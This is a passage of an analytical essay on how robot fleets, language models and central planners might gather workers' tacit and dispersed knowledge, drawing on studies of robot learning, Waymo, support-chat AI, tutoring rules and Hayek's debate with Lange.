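Before the robots began learning from their own attempts, the model packed a phone successfully 79.2 percent of the time. Training with 96 robots raised this to 98.3 percent, or 118 out of 120 trials, on two robots that had supplied none of the data. Training with only eight robots made the model worse. Each robot practiced for the same length of time, so a fleet of 96 collected six times as much experience as a fleet of 16, and the experiment can't show whether the variety among robots mattered or only the total hours of practice. Running 16 robots for six times as long would help settle this.

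Across five tasks, the average success rate rose from 81.0 to 97.3 percent, 16.7 points higher than that of people operating the same robots by remote control. Someone packing phones with their own hands would probably do much better than those operators, who had to work through a robot's arms.

At the earlier stage, when people were still correcting the robots, training with a single robot sometimes lowered the success rate. The paper suggests that the model may have adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

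Companies are also collecting data from robots at work. Physical Intelligence (2026) presents results from two partners. Weave's robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat. Including their data in the first, broad round of training cut missed grasps by 42 percent and human interventions by 50 percent. Ultra's robots pack online orders, and one worked a full shift with 96.4 percent autonomy. When the model gets stuck, a person steps in remotely, and that correction becomes data for the next version. The partners reported these figures themselves, from their own sites.

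Since October 2026, other companies have been able to apply to upload their own data and adapt the shared model to their robots. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) reports that the early users all followed much the same process. They collected demonstrations, trained the model, tested it, and used its failures, such as with an inside-out garment, to decide what to record next. MYCIN's builders also worked from one failure to the next, but they needed an expert to state a new rule each time, while these companies only need someone who can show the robot what to do.

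### Different bodies and missing touch

A company can copy a model's weights exactly, but the copy may be of little use to a robot with a different body. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term "embodiment gap" for problems that require extra work on the new robot after such a transfer. A plan such as "put the cup in the sink" suits almost any robot, but the movements that carry it out depend on the robot's arm length and number of fingers.

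One remedy is to share most of the model and add a small part for each body. *EgoScale* (2026) describes training a model on human hand movements, represented as 22 joint angles, and then using it on a robot whose three-fingered hand has seven. Small adapters translate between this hand and the shared part of the model.

Some recent models need less help. *WLA³* (2026) credits Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 with transferring skills between types of robot without further training. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that its model enabled a new robot to fold laundry without any recordings of that robot folding. Constantin's *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (2026) reports that by July 2026 a single Gemini model could control a humanoid robot's whole body, though its dexterity still lagged. In November, DeepMind released a successor to improve dexterity,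 reliability and speed of learning, according to InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026).

If skills can transfer between such different bodies, people's movements can also serve as training data. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it trained a model on more than a million hours of first-person video, or roughly 170 years of waking life. Such video could capture a lot of manual skill without anyone having to explain it.

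But a video of a hand moving doesn't show how hard it presses. The Glasgow physicists could not have learned from a video how much grease to leave on a sapphire's thread. The phone-packing study suggests that robots can do more without touch than one might expect. Its robots used only three cameras and readings from their own joints, and they succeeded 97.5 percent of the time at a task that included pushing a plug into a power strip. Jobs that skilled workers do mainly by feel are probably harder, and for those someone would have to put sensors in the robots' fingers and record what they measure.

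### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo runs the best-documented large fleet, and all its cars use the same driving system, the Waymo Driver. Waymo says that by the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around five cities. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that the company equated an earlier total of 220 million miles with over 250 human lifetimes of driving.

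Over those first 220 million miles, through March 2026, Waymo's cars were in 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, according to company figures quoted by CleanTechnica. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that the cars had 68 percent fewer crashes, per mile, of the kind people typically report to the police.

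These figures are good evidence that the cars are safer than people on the streets where they operate, but weaker evidence that pooled experience is the reason. The institute's president pointed out that human drivers can be drunk, drowsy or distracted. A car that never gets tired would crash less often even if it had learned nothing from the rest of the fleet. The human crash rates Waymo used for comparison were for surface streets, so they don't show how the cars compare with people on freeways.

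On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Similar incidents had happened before, and a widely shared video showed a Waymo trying to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped all freeway trips, which it had been offering in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's restriction will stay until the company corrects the problems.

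The cars didn't need Hayek's knowledge of time and place to avoid the closed section of road. Past driving could not have told them that a crew had closed it that day, but human drivers often don't know about a closure in advance either. They see the cones and signs and keep out. Recognizing a closure is a general skill, and so is understanding why a line of police cars has slowed down. A fleet could learn both from past examples if it had enough of them. Waymo may have had too few, since it offered freeway trips in less than half of its areas.

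So the failure probably has more to do with rare events than with temporary local facts. Still, if the three cars arrived one after another, a message from the first might have kept the other two out. Such communication takes seconds and doesn't change the model's weights. A fleet needs it as well as training, because a closed lane may reopen before a model has learned that it is closed.

The incident also shows a drawback of giving every machine the same model. Suppose a driver has a 1 percent chance of misreading a certain set of cones. If three drivers judge the cones independently, the chance that all three get it wrong is one in a million. Three copies of one model, given the same scene, will tend to make the same mistake, so the chance is closer to one in a hundred. But once engineers have a fix, they can apply it to every car.

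### Learning without collecting the data

A fleet can use federated learning, in which the machines keep their recordings and send a central computer only changes to the model. One reason to keep recordings on the machines is that a household robot's cameras film the inside of someone's home. Another is that a factory may not want a competitor's robots to learn from its production line.

The usual method, federated averaging, starts when a central computer sends every machine the current weights. Each machine trains its copy for a while on its own data and returns the result. The central computer then takes an average,

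w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

where w_k is the set of weights from machine k, n_k is the number of examples that machine had and n is the total for all the machines. It sends the average out again, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose three machines have 100, 300 and 600 examples, and after training their values for one weight are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. A real model needs the same calculation for each of its weights, which may number in the billions.

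The central model can thus learn from recordings that nobody at the center has seen. But averaging can dilute unusual experience. If one robot in a thousand meets a rare problem, and all the robots have equal amounts of data, its weights make up only a thousandth of the average. The phone-packing system could search the whole fleet's recordings for the moments most relevant to a failure, which is much harder when the recordings stay on separate machines. Machines in very different settings may also pull the weights in opposite directions, producing an average that suits none of them. Privacy is also incomplete, because someone who studies a machine's update can sometimes work out part of the data behind it.

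### Skill that nobody can read

MYCIN's users could type WHY to see the rule behind a question. The phone-packing model has no such rules, because its skill is in its weights. Researchers can test the model and study parts of it, but nobody can learn how to close the box by reading the weights.

Weights therefore resemble both explicit and tacit knowledge. They are symbols that anyone with the file can store and copy without the owner, like a drawing, but nobody can put most of what they contain into words, just as a cyclist can't fully explain how to balance. The Glasgow group needed visits from a Moscow physicist to learn how he handled a thread, whereas a new robot of the same type only has to download the weights to perform about as well as the robots that practiced.

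The drawback is that a change can remove something nobody knew mattered, as happened with the impurity in Fogbank. Training on new data may make the model lose a skill, and the engineers will notice only if they test for it. Adding other robots' data lowered the small Open X-Embodiment model's performance on the Google robot by 19 points, which the researchers found by testing. Engineers can at least keep the old weights and go back to them, whereas the people who had made Fogbank had retired.

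Most of these fleets also pool the experience of many workers who all do the same job. This works well for a skill that one person could have, such as packing a phone, but much of a shipyard's knowledge lies in how welders and fitters have adjusted to each other. A model could perhaps learn that too from recordings of robots doing different jobs together, but ninety-six robots that each pack their own box don't provide such recordings.

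The phone-packing model does hold knowledge centrally for its one job. It can pack the box without further help from the people who demonstrated the task. If the manufacturer redesigned the box, the company might need those people again, much as DEC had to consult its engineers whenever it brought out a new component.

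## Learning workers' unwritten skills with language models

Most of what office staff know shows up only in what they write, say and decide. A language model can learn this knowledge in three ways. A company can train the model on records of people's work, such as chats, e-mails or screen recordings. It can have the model interview people, as knowledge engineers did in the 1980s. Or it can give the model a set of experts' decisions and have it write down the rules the experts seem to have followed.

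How the knowledge is stored depends on how the model learns it. Training stores it in the model's weights, as with the robot fleets. Interviewing people and inferring rules both produce a document. The model writes this document from its context, which is the text and data available to it during one task. Other copies of the model don't have access to that context, so they can't use anything the document leaves out.

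### A tool trained on support chats

The best evidence on training comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. The best agents tended to ask more questions before offering a solution. Managers did little to spread this habit, since in weekly coaching sessions they often told agents to be quicker without explaining how.

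A software company further trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on past customer support chats labeled with outcomes such as how long the chat took and whether the agent solved the problem. Chats by top performers had more weight in the training. The tool followed each live chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. It also linked to the firm's technical documents. It made no suggestions on topics with too little training data.

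Only two people taught agents to use the tool, and the firm had a limited budget for it, so members of the same team got it at different times, mostly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had just received it with others who were still waiting:

y(i,t) = δ(t) + α(i) + β·AI(i,t) + γ·X(i,t) + ε(i,t)

y is the number of problems that agent i solved per hour in month t. δ covers whatever affected all agents that month, such as tax season, and α covers lasting differences between agents. X covers experience in the job, and ε is the remaining variation. AI is 1 if the agent has the tool and 0 otherwise, so β is the tool's effect. The estimate of β was 0.30 more problems solved per hour, an increase of 15 percent. Without the adjustments for individual agents and their experience, the estimate would have been 24 percent, partly because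 agents who got the tool were already better than those who never did.

| Agents | Effect on problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | 15% more |
| Least skilled fifth | 36% more |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| Less than a month in the job | 0.7 more |
| More than a year in the job | None |

After two months, new agents who had the tool from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour. Agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. Among the most skilled and most experienced agents, customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved both fell slightly.

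### Whether the tool spread the best agents' practice

One would expect this pattern if the tool passed on the best agents' habits, which would be new to novices but familiar to the best agents themselves. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones in their chats, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

A better test came when technical failures took the tool offline for a few minutes or hours. Agents who had used it still finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster than they had before they got it. The advantage grew with months of use, and it appeared among agents who had followed the tool's suggestions closely but not among those who had mostly ignored them. These estimates are rough because failures were rare, but they suggest that the model had learned some of the best agents' skill and that other agents had learned it from the suggestions,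 without anyone having to explain it.

The tool could also have helped in more ordinary ways. GPT-3 already wrote fluent, polite English, and the agents' English improved, especially among those outside the United States. Links to the right technical document would also help beginners. It would be a cleaner test to give some agents a version trained without the extra weight on top performers' chats.

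The tool seems to have pooled agents' dispersed experience as well as spreading a tacit skill, because fluency alone doesn't easily explain which problems it helped with most. Agents handled the most common questions about 10 percent faster with the tool, and moderately rare ones 14 percent faster. An individual agent may seldom have seen a question about, say, withholding an employee's wages for child support, but the firm as a whole had answered it many times. For the rarest questions the gain fell to 11 percent, presumably because there were too few past chats to learn from.

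The tool still depended on top agents, whose chats the company kept using for training. Those agents followed its suggestions more and more, even though doing so slightly lowered the quality of their work. If they end up mostly repeating the tool, later versions will have less to learn from them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this during the study, since agents who started with a later version gained about as much as those who started with an earlier one. But a period of months may be too short for the problem to appear.

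### Rules inferred from tutors' replies

A trainee can't learn a skill by reading a model's weights. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could write down what experts do in a form that beginners can use. They started with 700 short exchanges in which a child in first to fifth grade makes a mistake in mathematics. Each came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given.

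Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they choose a reply and turned the answers into a three-step framework. Cho and colleagues instead gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the exchanges, as many as fit in its context, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. Like the soybean program, GPT-4o learned from cases, but it could use ordinary conversation and wrote its rules in plain English. The version of the rules that Cho and colleagues used had eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort (step 2) and ending with encouragement (step 8).

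They then recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics, gave each person one of four kinds of guidance or none, and had them each reply to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table, based on 456 people, shows how far the novices' average scores were below the experts' for the same mistakes.

| Guidance | Points behind the experts |
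|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Rules GPT-4o wrote without seeing any exchanges | 0.48 |
| Rules from the exchanges, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| The framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Rules from the exchanges, with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

The rules that GPT-4o drew from actual replies cut the gap by 0.517 points more than the experts' stated framework did. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell.

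I'd put less weight on it than they do, for several reasons that their own results supply.

The improvement was mostly in caring, where novices scored 0.818 points higher than with the experts' framework. The overall score is the average of caring and usefulness, so usefulness rose by only about 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The experts' framework does include encouragement, but only among long lists of possible strategies and intentions, where a beginner could easily overlook it. The difference may therefore come more from how the researchers arranged the experts' knowledge than from what the experts were able to say.

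General advice on encouraging students is also easy to find. In another test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, following either its inferred rules or tips on correcting students from two university teaching websites. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but replies based on the inferred rules scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness, while those based on the tips scored at least as high on caring. This is better evidence that the model had found something specific to teaching mathematics, although a model wrote the replies.

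GPT-4o also did most of the scoring, and it rated its own replies, written with the inferred rules, 0.675 points above the expert teachers'. As a check, eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies. Their rankings agreed fairly closely with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) and less closely on usefulness (0.54). Scoring by a model from another company, xAI, gave similar results. But the study measured only the quality of single replies, so it can't show whether children would learn more from tutors who used the rules.

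The method needs a reasonably capable model. Two of Anthropic's 2025 models largely reproduced the results for replies written by a model, but rules from a weaker one, released in March 2024, were no better than no guidance.

### What written rules leave out

Even good rules may miss part of what experts respond to. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much, using 42 tasks such as predicting which papers win prizes, which code changes a program's maintainers accept and which jokes readers vote for. For each task, they had language models search for criteria that could be stated in words. They then trained one model to predict people's choices from scores on those criteria, and another to predict them from both the scores and the texts themselves. If the second model predicts better, the texts contain useful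 information that the criteria miss.

It predicted better in every field. The researchers estimated that criteria stated in words could account for at least 85 percent of people's shared preferences in code, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61 to 85 percent in humor, fiction and peer review. Their search might have missed some good criteria, so they used the rate at which new ones were still turning up to estimate how much the missing ones could add.

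The gap tended to be wider when more people had taken part in the judgment. This fits Collins's idea that a group can have tacit knowledge of what is appropriate. Spangher and colleagues say they have ruled out other explanations, but they don't claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge.

A company that wants to keep an expert's judgment can train a language model on the expert's decisions. This may preserve the part of that judgment that written rules lose, but a new employee can study written rules and a manager can spot mistakes in them. Training also takes many examples. Spangher and colleagues had 2.8 million texts, while a specialist in a rare kind of repair may leave a few hundred records.

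### Interviewing scattered employees

If people's work leaves few records, someone has to ask them what they know. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an interviewer from a language model and tested it in 864 simulations, with language models also playing the employees.

In each simulation, one employee started out knowing everything about a table of data, including what each column meant. These facts then spread through the company like an infection, at a rate that fell over time:

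β(t) = β₀e^(−γt)

Here β₀ is the initial rate and γ is how fast it falls. By the end, some employees knew about several columns and others about none. The interviewer began with someone at the bottom of the hierarchy. After each answer, it revised its description of the table, scored the description and looked for gaps. It then asked another question or moved on to someone else, often a colleague the employee had recommended.

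In 820 of the 864 simulations (94.9 percent), the final description mentioned every column. The interviewer often did this without finding the employee who knew everything. In companies of 200, it reached that person only 14 percent of the time, and it contacted employees about 36 times on average. A patient interviewer can apparently piece together dispersed knowledge by following employees' beliefs about who knows what.

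Mentioning every column is easy to achieve, though, especially since the interviewer knew the table's columns at the start and only had to learn about them. A model compared the final descriptions with the originals and rated the final ones 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness but 2.7 for coherence.

Zuin and colleagues call this knowledge tacit, although it is easy to state what a column means. Each simulated employee was given its share of the knowledge in the background text describing its role. The simulated employees were never too busy to answer or worried about their jobs, and they had no knowledge they couldn't put into words. The simulations therefore test how to find dispersed explicit knowledge, which is useful, but not how to elicit a skill. The researchers have begun trying the interviewer on real employees at their own company, Kunumi, and report better documentation as a preliminary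 result.

Sundaresan (2026), in *Hivemind*, proposes capturing workers' knowledge without interviewing them. People who work with an AI assistant often reveal the reasons for their decisions, and the assistant can save them. If Alice has a login problem that Bob solved three months ago, her assistant could get his reasoning from his assistant, without interrupting him and without a central store. Sundaresan has built a prototype but has not measured any benefit, and accepts that such memories can't capture bodily skills or what a group knows collectively.

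### Knowledge that comes from belonging to a field

Harry Collins, who studied the laser builders and the sapphire measurements, doubts that a model can become an expert from text. He argues that scientists learn whom to trust and what to ignore by spending time with each other. Collins is not a physicist, but he has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and has twice passed for one in imitation tests.

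*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) describes putting two questions to several models. One was whether existing detectors could pick up an unusual, symmetrical "breathing" wave. Most answers were bland, and some contained bizarre suggestions that ignored basic facts of the work, including the fact that a large detector can't be turned to face another way.

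The other question deliberately included a false claim that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a 10-solar-mass neutron star spiraling into a 1,000-solar-mass black hole. It asked for a paper announcing the discovery. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a pair, because the frequency of the pair's gravitational waves would be too low.

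But a model wouldn't need to belong to the field to catch either error. The limit on neutron stars is in textbooks, and so is a formula for the frequency of the waves just before the two objects merge. It is roughly

f ≈ 4,400 / M

in cycles per second, where M is their total mass in solar masses. For this pair it gives about 4, and LIGO detects very little below 10. The models probably had this knowledge somewhere in their weights and failed to apply it, perhaps because the request was to write a paper and not to check a claim. A physicist would have been suspicious at once, and this readiness to be suspicious may be what Collins has in mind. Two questions to unnamed models can't settle whether it takes years of face-to-face contact to acquire. The paper's main experiment used GPT-5.1 in November 2025, so newer models might also do better.

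Language models are limited in a different way when the work is manual. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

The support agents and tutors worked alone, like the phone-packing robots, so neither study shows whether a model could learn how crew members adjust to each other.

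### Why workers may hold back

Workers who expect a model to replace them have a reason not to teach it. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, analyze this with a model of bargaining over two periods. The firm's position in the second period depends on what it could produce without the worker, using an AI system trained on records from the first. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the worker's pay is

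w = (y − a) / 2

where y is what the firm produces with the worker and a is what it could produce with the AI system alone.

Suppose a worker who shares everything produces 100 in each period. An AI system trained on complete records could produce 60 alone, but one trained on a worker who held back half could produce only 20. Both sides know in advance whether the worker will hold back.

| | Pay in period 1 | Pay in period 2 | Worker's total | Firm's total |
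|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Worker shares everything, unaware of the AI system | 50 | 20 | 70 | 130 |
| Worker holds back half in period 1 | 25 | 40 | 65 | 85 |

Once the two sides have agreed on first-period pay, holding back raises the worker's second-period pay from 20 to 40. But the firm expects this and offers less from the start, so in this example both sides end up worse off than if the AI system did not exist. A firm could then gain by promising not to train on its workers' records, if the workers believed the promise.

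The support agents were probably closer to the second row. In 2020, few of them probably had reason to think that their chats could train a competitor, and performance bonuses made up an estimated 20 to 40 percent of their pay. Companies that train models on their workers' chats now may get less from their best people.

Cullen and colleagues tested whether knowing that AI systems learn from records of their work changes what workers share. In early 2025, they showed 1,039 American workers one of two short videos about AI at work, only one of which explained how such systems learn from these records. Those who saw the explanation scored 35 percent higher on a combined index of unwillingness to document their work, demonstrate their skills or accept more monitoring. The index measures only stated intentions. When the researchers asked to use participants' survey answers to train an AI system,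 the explanation reduced willingness by just 3 percent.

A later version of the experiment found a much larger effect on an actual choice. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the same paper's March 2026 draft, reports that 971 people could earn a $10 bonus by sharing their past survey data. Among those who had seen the explanation, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. With roughly 485 people in each group, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

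The new video mentioned that the participants' own survey answers could train AI systems, which may be why it had more effect. Many of these people earn money by answering surveys, so they were protecting a real but small source of income. Someone deciding whether to reveal twenty years of experience has more to lose and an employer who may notice.

Surveys that ask workers whether they have sabotaged their company's AI are weaker evidence, because the answers depend heavily on what people count as sabotage. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports that 30 percent of those who admitted sabotage gave fear of losing their job as their main reason.

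### Recording work without asking

A company can try to get around this reluctance by recording people instead of asking them to explain. Meta records employees' screens and keystrokes to train agents that carry out tasks, according to *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026). Many people have discussed the program as surveillance, but the paper focuses on the narrower problem that a company's AI systems may keep using workers' expertise after those workers leave.

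Workers still have some control over what such recordings capture. In the 2025 survey by Cullen and colleagues, about 60 percent said they had useful information about their work in personal messages or private AI chat histories, which an employer's software may not capture. Workers can also slow down or avoid the channels that the company monitors. Respondents who had seen the explanation were somewhat more likely to say they would do so, but the difference was not statistically significant.

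Seventy percent of the workers the researchers asked favored a right to sell their data. In the bargaining model, such a right removes workers' reason to hold back but may not help them much. If two workers know the same things, the firm needs records from only one of them, so they compete until the price falls to almost nothing. Cullen and colleagues conclude that workers would do better to bargain as a group. An expert whose knowledge nobody else shares, as seems to have been true of Campbell's cooker specialist, would be in a much stronger position to bargain alone.

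## Whether a central AI could do the work of prices

A company that trains a model on its employees' chats tries to gather what many people know into one place. In the socialist calculation debate, some economists hoped a government could do something similar for a whole economy, and others thought it impossible. AI has revived the debate because a planner could now have far more data, and far more capacity to use it, than anyone expected when the debate began.

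### Mises's challenge and Lange's answer

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) imagined a society in which the community owns all the land, factories and machines. People there could still trade consumer goods. If smokers swap one cigar for five cigarettes, an official who gives out three cigarettes in place of a cigar is cheating whoever gets the cigarettes. But nobody would buy or sell a blast furnace, so a furnace would have no price. Mises concluded that planners couldn't compare what they put into production with what they got out. They might know that one method takes more steel and another more copper, but not which method costs more.

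The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered Mises in the 1930s by arguing that planners could set the prices themselves. In his scheme, people would choose their own jobs and buy consumer goods in ordinary markets. A Central Planning Board would announce prices for materials and machines. The managers of state factories would take these prices as given, produce as cheaply as they could, and expand until one more unit cost as much as it sold for. The Board would raise the price of any material that ran short and lower the price of any that piled up.

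### The price of tin

Hayek explained what prices do with an example in which either a source of tin has disappeared or someone has found a valuable new use for it. He thought it "very significant" that the other users of tin don't need to know which happened.

Suppose the world's mines supply 100 tons a month, which three kinds of manufacturers buy at $20 a kilo. Then a mine closes and supply falls to 80 tons. At $20, manufacturers still want 100 tons, so they bid against each other until the price reaches $24.

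| Buyers | Tons bought at $20 | Tons bought at $24 |
|---|---|---|
| Solder makers | 40 | 38 |
| Can makers | 40 | 32 |
| Pewter makers | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

Solder makers have no good substitute for tin, so they hardly cut back, while pewter makers halve their purchases. Nobody had to ask either group how much tin it could do without. Now suppose every mine stays open but a new industry starts buying 20 tons a month. That again leaves 80 tons for everyone else, and the price again rises to $24. The old buyers cut back by the same amounts as before, whether or not they have heard of the new industry.

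Manufacturers of cans who switch to aluminum then drive up its price, so other users of aluminum economize too, most of them without ever learning that the change began with tin. Hayek compared the price system to telecommunications, with each producer watching a few prices as an engineer watches a few dials.

But the cause sometimes matters. A can maker deciding whether to buy machines for aluminum cans needs to know whether the mine has closed for good or its workers are on strike for two weeks. It can't learn this from today's price, so manufacturers also read the news and call their suppliers. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that prices often don't convey enough information, and that this is why firms bring some activities under one management (Davidson, 2024, *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*).

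### Hayek's reply to Lange

Lange's Board could handle the tin shortage without questioning manufacturers either. It would only have to notice that stocks were running down. Suppose it changes the price once a month by

change in price = k × (demand − supply)

with k at 10 cents per ton. At $20 the shortage is 20 tons, so the next price is $22. That leaves a shortage of 10 tons, so the Board raises the price to $23, then to $23.50, halving the remaining error each month as it approaches $24.

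Hayek replied in 1940, in an article that he later included in *Individualism and Economic Order*. He granted that trial and error would be fairly reasonable if conditions stayed the same for long periods. But conditions change every day, so the method's success depends on how quickly prices can follow. The Board's new price could take effect only after managers had reported a change, officials had checked the reports and everyone had been told the price. Until then, a manager facing a sudden shortage couldn't offer more money to end it.

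The Board would also have to set one price for a whole class of goods, ignoring differences in quality and location. Many important goods, such as ships, buildings and heavy machinery, are made to order, with different bidders each time. To price these, officials would have to go through the calculations of every possible supplier and customer.

Uber has since overcome the problems of delay and coarseness for at least one standard service. It raises fares in neighborhoods where passengers outnumber drivers, and it can change them within minutes. This is close to Lange's procedure, with a computer as the Board. But drivers can turn down a trip, and passengers can take a rival's car or the bus, so the company soon finds out if it has set a bad price. Pricing a ship is still much harder, because there may never be another exactly like it.

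### Solving the equations

Lange returned to the argument in 1967, after computers had become available. In theory, a system of simultaneous equations gives the prices at which supply matches demand for every good, and his trial-and-error method had been a way to solve these equations. Lange now wrote that a computer could solve them in "less than a second". He called the market a "computing device of the preelectronic age" that was slow and tended to fluctuate. He conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and he expected markets for consumer goods to remain.

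Soviet planners were less optimistic. In a 1990 foreword to Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev, an opponent of socialism who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, recalls another Soviet economist joking that a complete and balanced plan for the next year would take 30,000 years to prepare, even with computers. Maltsev says the government set 22 million prices.

Computing power is a much smaller obstacle now. If an economy has 22 million products, each made directly from 100 others, a computer can calculate how much of each to make by starting with the goods consumers want, then adding the inputs for those goods, the inputs for those inputs, and so on. Each round takes 2.2 billion multiplications, so a hundred rounds take 220 billion, which a good desktop computer can do in a few minutes. *Against Hayek* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 2007) defends planning partly on computational grounds like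 these. Finding the best plan is much harder than finding one that balances inputs and outputs, but markets don't find the best plan either.

The harder part is getting the 2.2 billion figures for how much of each input every product needs. They have to come from the factories, and some change whenever a factory buys a new machine. Lange assumed these figures were available in his 1967 essay, so he didn't answer Hayek's 1945 argument about dispersed knowledge.

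### Project Cybersyn

Chile tried to collect some of these facts by computer. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalizing many companies and needed a way to manage them. In July 1971, Fernando Flores, a young engineer in the government, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British expert in management who drew on cybernetics, the study of control and communication. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012) quotes Flores as wanting to use Beer's ideas "on a national scale". The result was Project Cybersyn.

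*Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes how the project's engineers built models of nationalized factories and a network for sending data quickly between the factory floor and the government. The plan was for each factory to send a few figures by telex about once a day, such as its output, stocks of raw materials and number of absent workers. A computer in Santiago would compare each figure with its normal range. If a figure fell outside that range, the factory's managers would hear first, and higher officials would hear only if the problem continued.

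Chile never finished the system, and a military coup ended Allende's government in September 1973. But the telex network was useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike. Officials used it to locate supplies, working trucks and open roads. The center got local facts fast enough to act on them, mainly because people could send each other messages rather than because a computer had worked out what to do.

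Cybersyn didn't set prices or calculate a plan for the economy, so Davidson gives it too large a role in the debate by treating it as an attempt to carry out Lange's 1967 proposal. If a copper mine's output had fallen by a tenth, an alarm in Santiago would have alerted officials but not helped them decide whether wire makers or pipe makers should get less copper. Even a finished Cybersyn would have tested only whether factories could report to the center in time, and the project ended too early to show whether regular reporting improved production.

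### Getting local facts to the center in time

Large retailers now collect far more data than the few daily figures Cybersyn received. In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite, which let managers there see sales of individual products as they happened. By 1991 its system was writing each store's orders automatically. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that a distant head office with such data may now know more than a local shopkeeper about half-empty trucks and surplus stock.

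Hayek used almost the same examples. Such facts are easy to state, so sensors and networks can now send them anywhere within seconds. Technology has probably weakened his argument more on this point than on any other.

Speed still favors local decisions in a few cases. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention vehicles on Mars, which have to act on their own because signals take minutes to arrive. On Earth, a bigger limitation is that a central AI can use a fact only if someone has decided to record it. Walmart knows when a store sells its last carton of peppermint ice cream, but its records may not show how many customers later looked in the freezer and left.

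### Skills and false reports

A planner would also need knowledge that people can't state. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines argued that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and that a centralized intelligence would face the same problem as central planners. DBx (2026), a contributor to the blog Cafe Hayek, quotes this approvingly from the *Wall Street Journal* and adds that an abacus could replace markets just as well as AI could. But unlike an abacus, AI can learn some skills that nobody has put into words, as the support tool trained on past chats and the robots that learned to pack phones both did.

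Both had plenty of examples to learn from, though. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI does worse in rare situations with little data, but they expect this gap to shrink. A central AI could therefore learn a common skill such as packing long before it learned how one mechanic keeps an unusual old machine running, so this obstacle is shrinking at very different speeds for different jobs.

Better recording doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Suppose two factories each need 60 tons of tin, and a planner with only 100 tons divides it in proportion to their requests. If both are honest, each gets 50 tons. If one asks for 90, it gets the 60 tons it needs and the honest one gets 40. The honest manager learns to ask for 90 too. Each factory then gets 50 tons again, and the planner's figures overstate the need for tin by half.

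A manager who has to pay for tin has a reason not to ask for more than the factory needs. The managers in Lange's proposal would also pay, but with the state's money. Hayek therefore objected that a planner couldn't rely on what managers said about how much capital they could use well, because they had no property of their own to lose and the state would bear all the risk.

AI can make some of these lies harder to get away with by comparing a factory's reports with its deliveries, its electricity use and the records of similar plants. This is a good way to check what happened, but Hayek pointed out that the authority would also have to judge what a manager could have done. If only one factory makes a certain turbine, there is no similar plant to compare it with. Like workers who hold back from training their replacements, its managers have little reason to volunteer that they could make the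 turbine more cheaply. Managers can also use AI to write more convincing excuses. Private companies have trouble with inflated budgets too, but their investors can take their money elsewhere.

### Knowledge that does not exist yet

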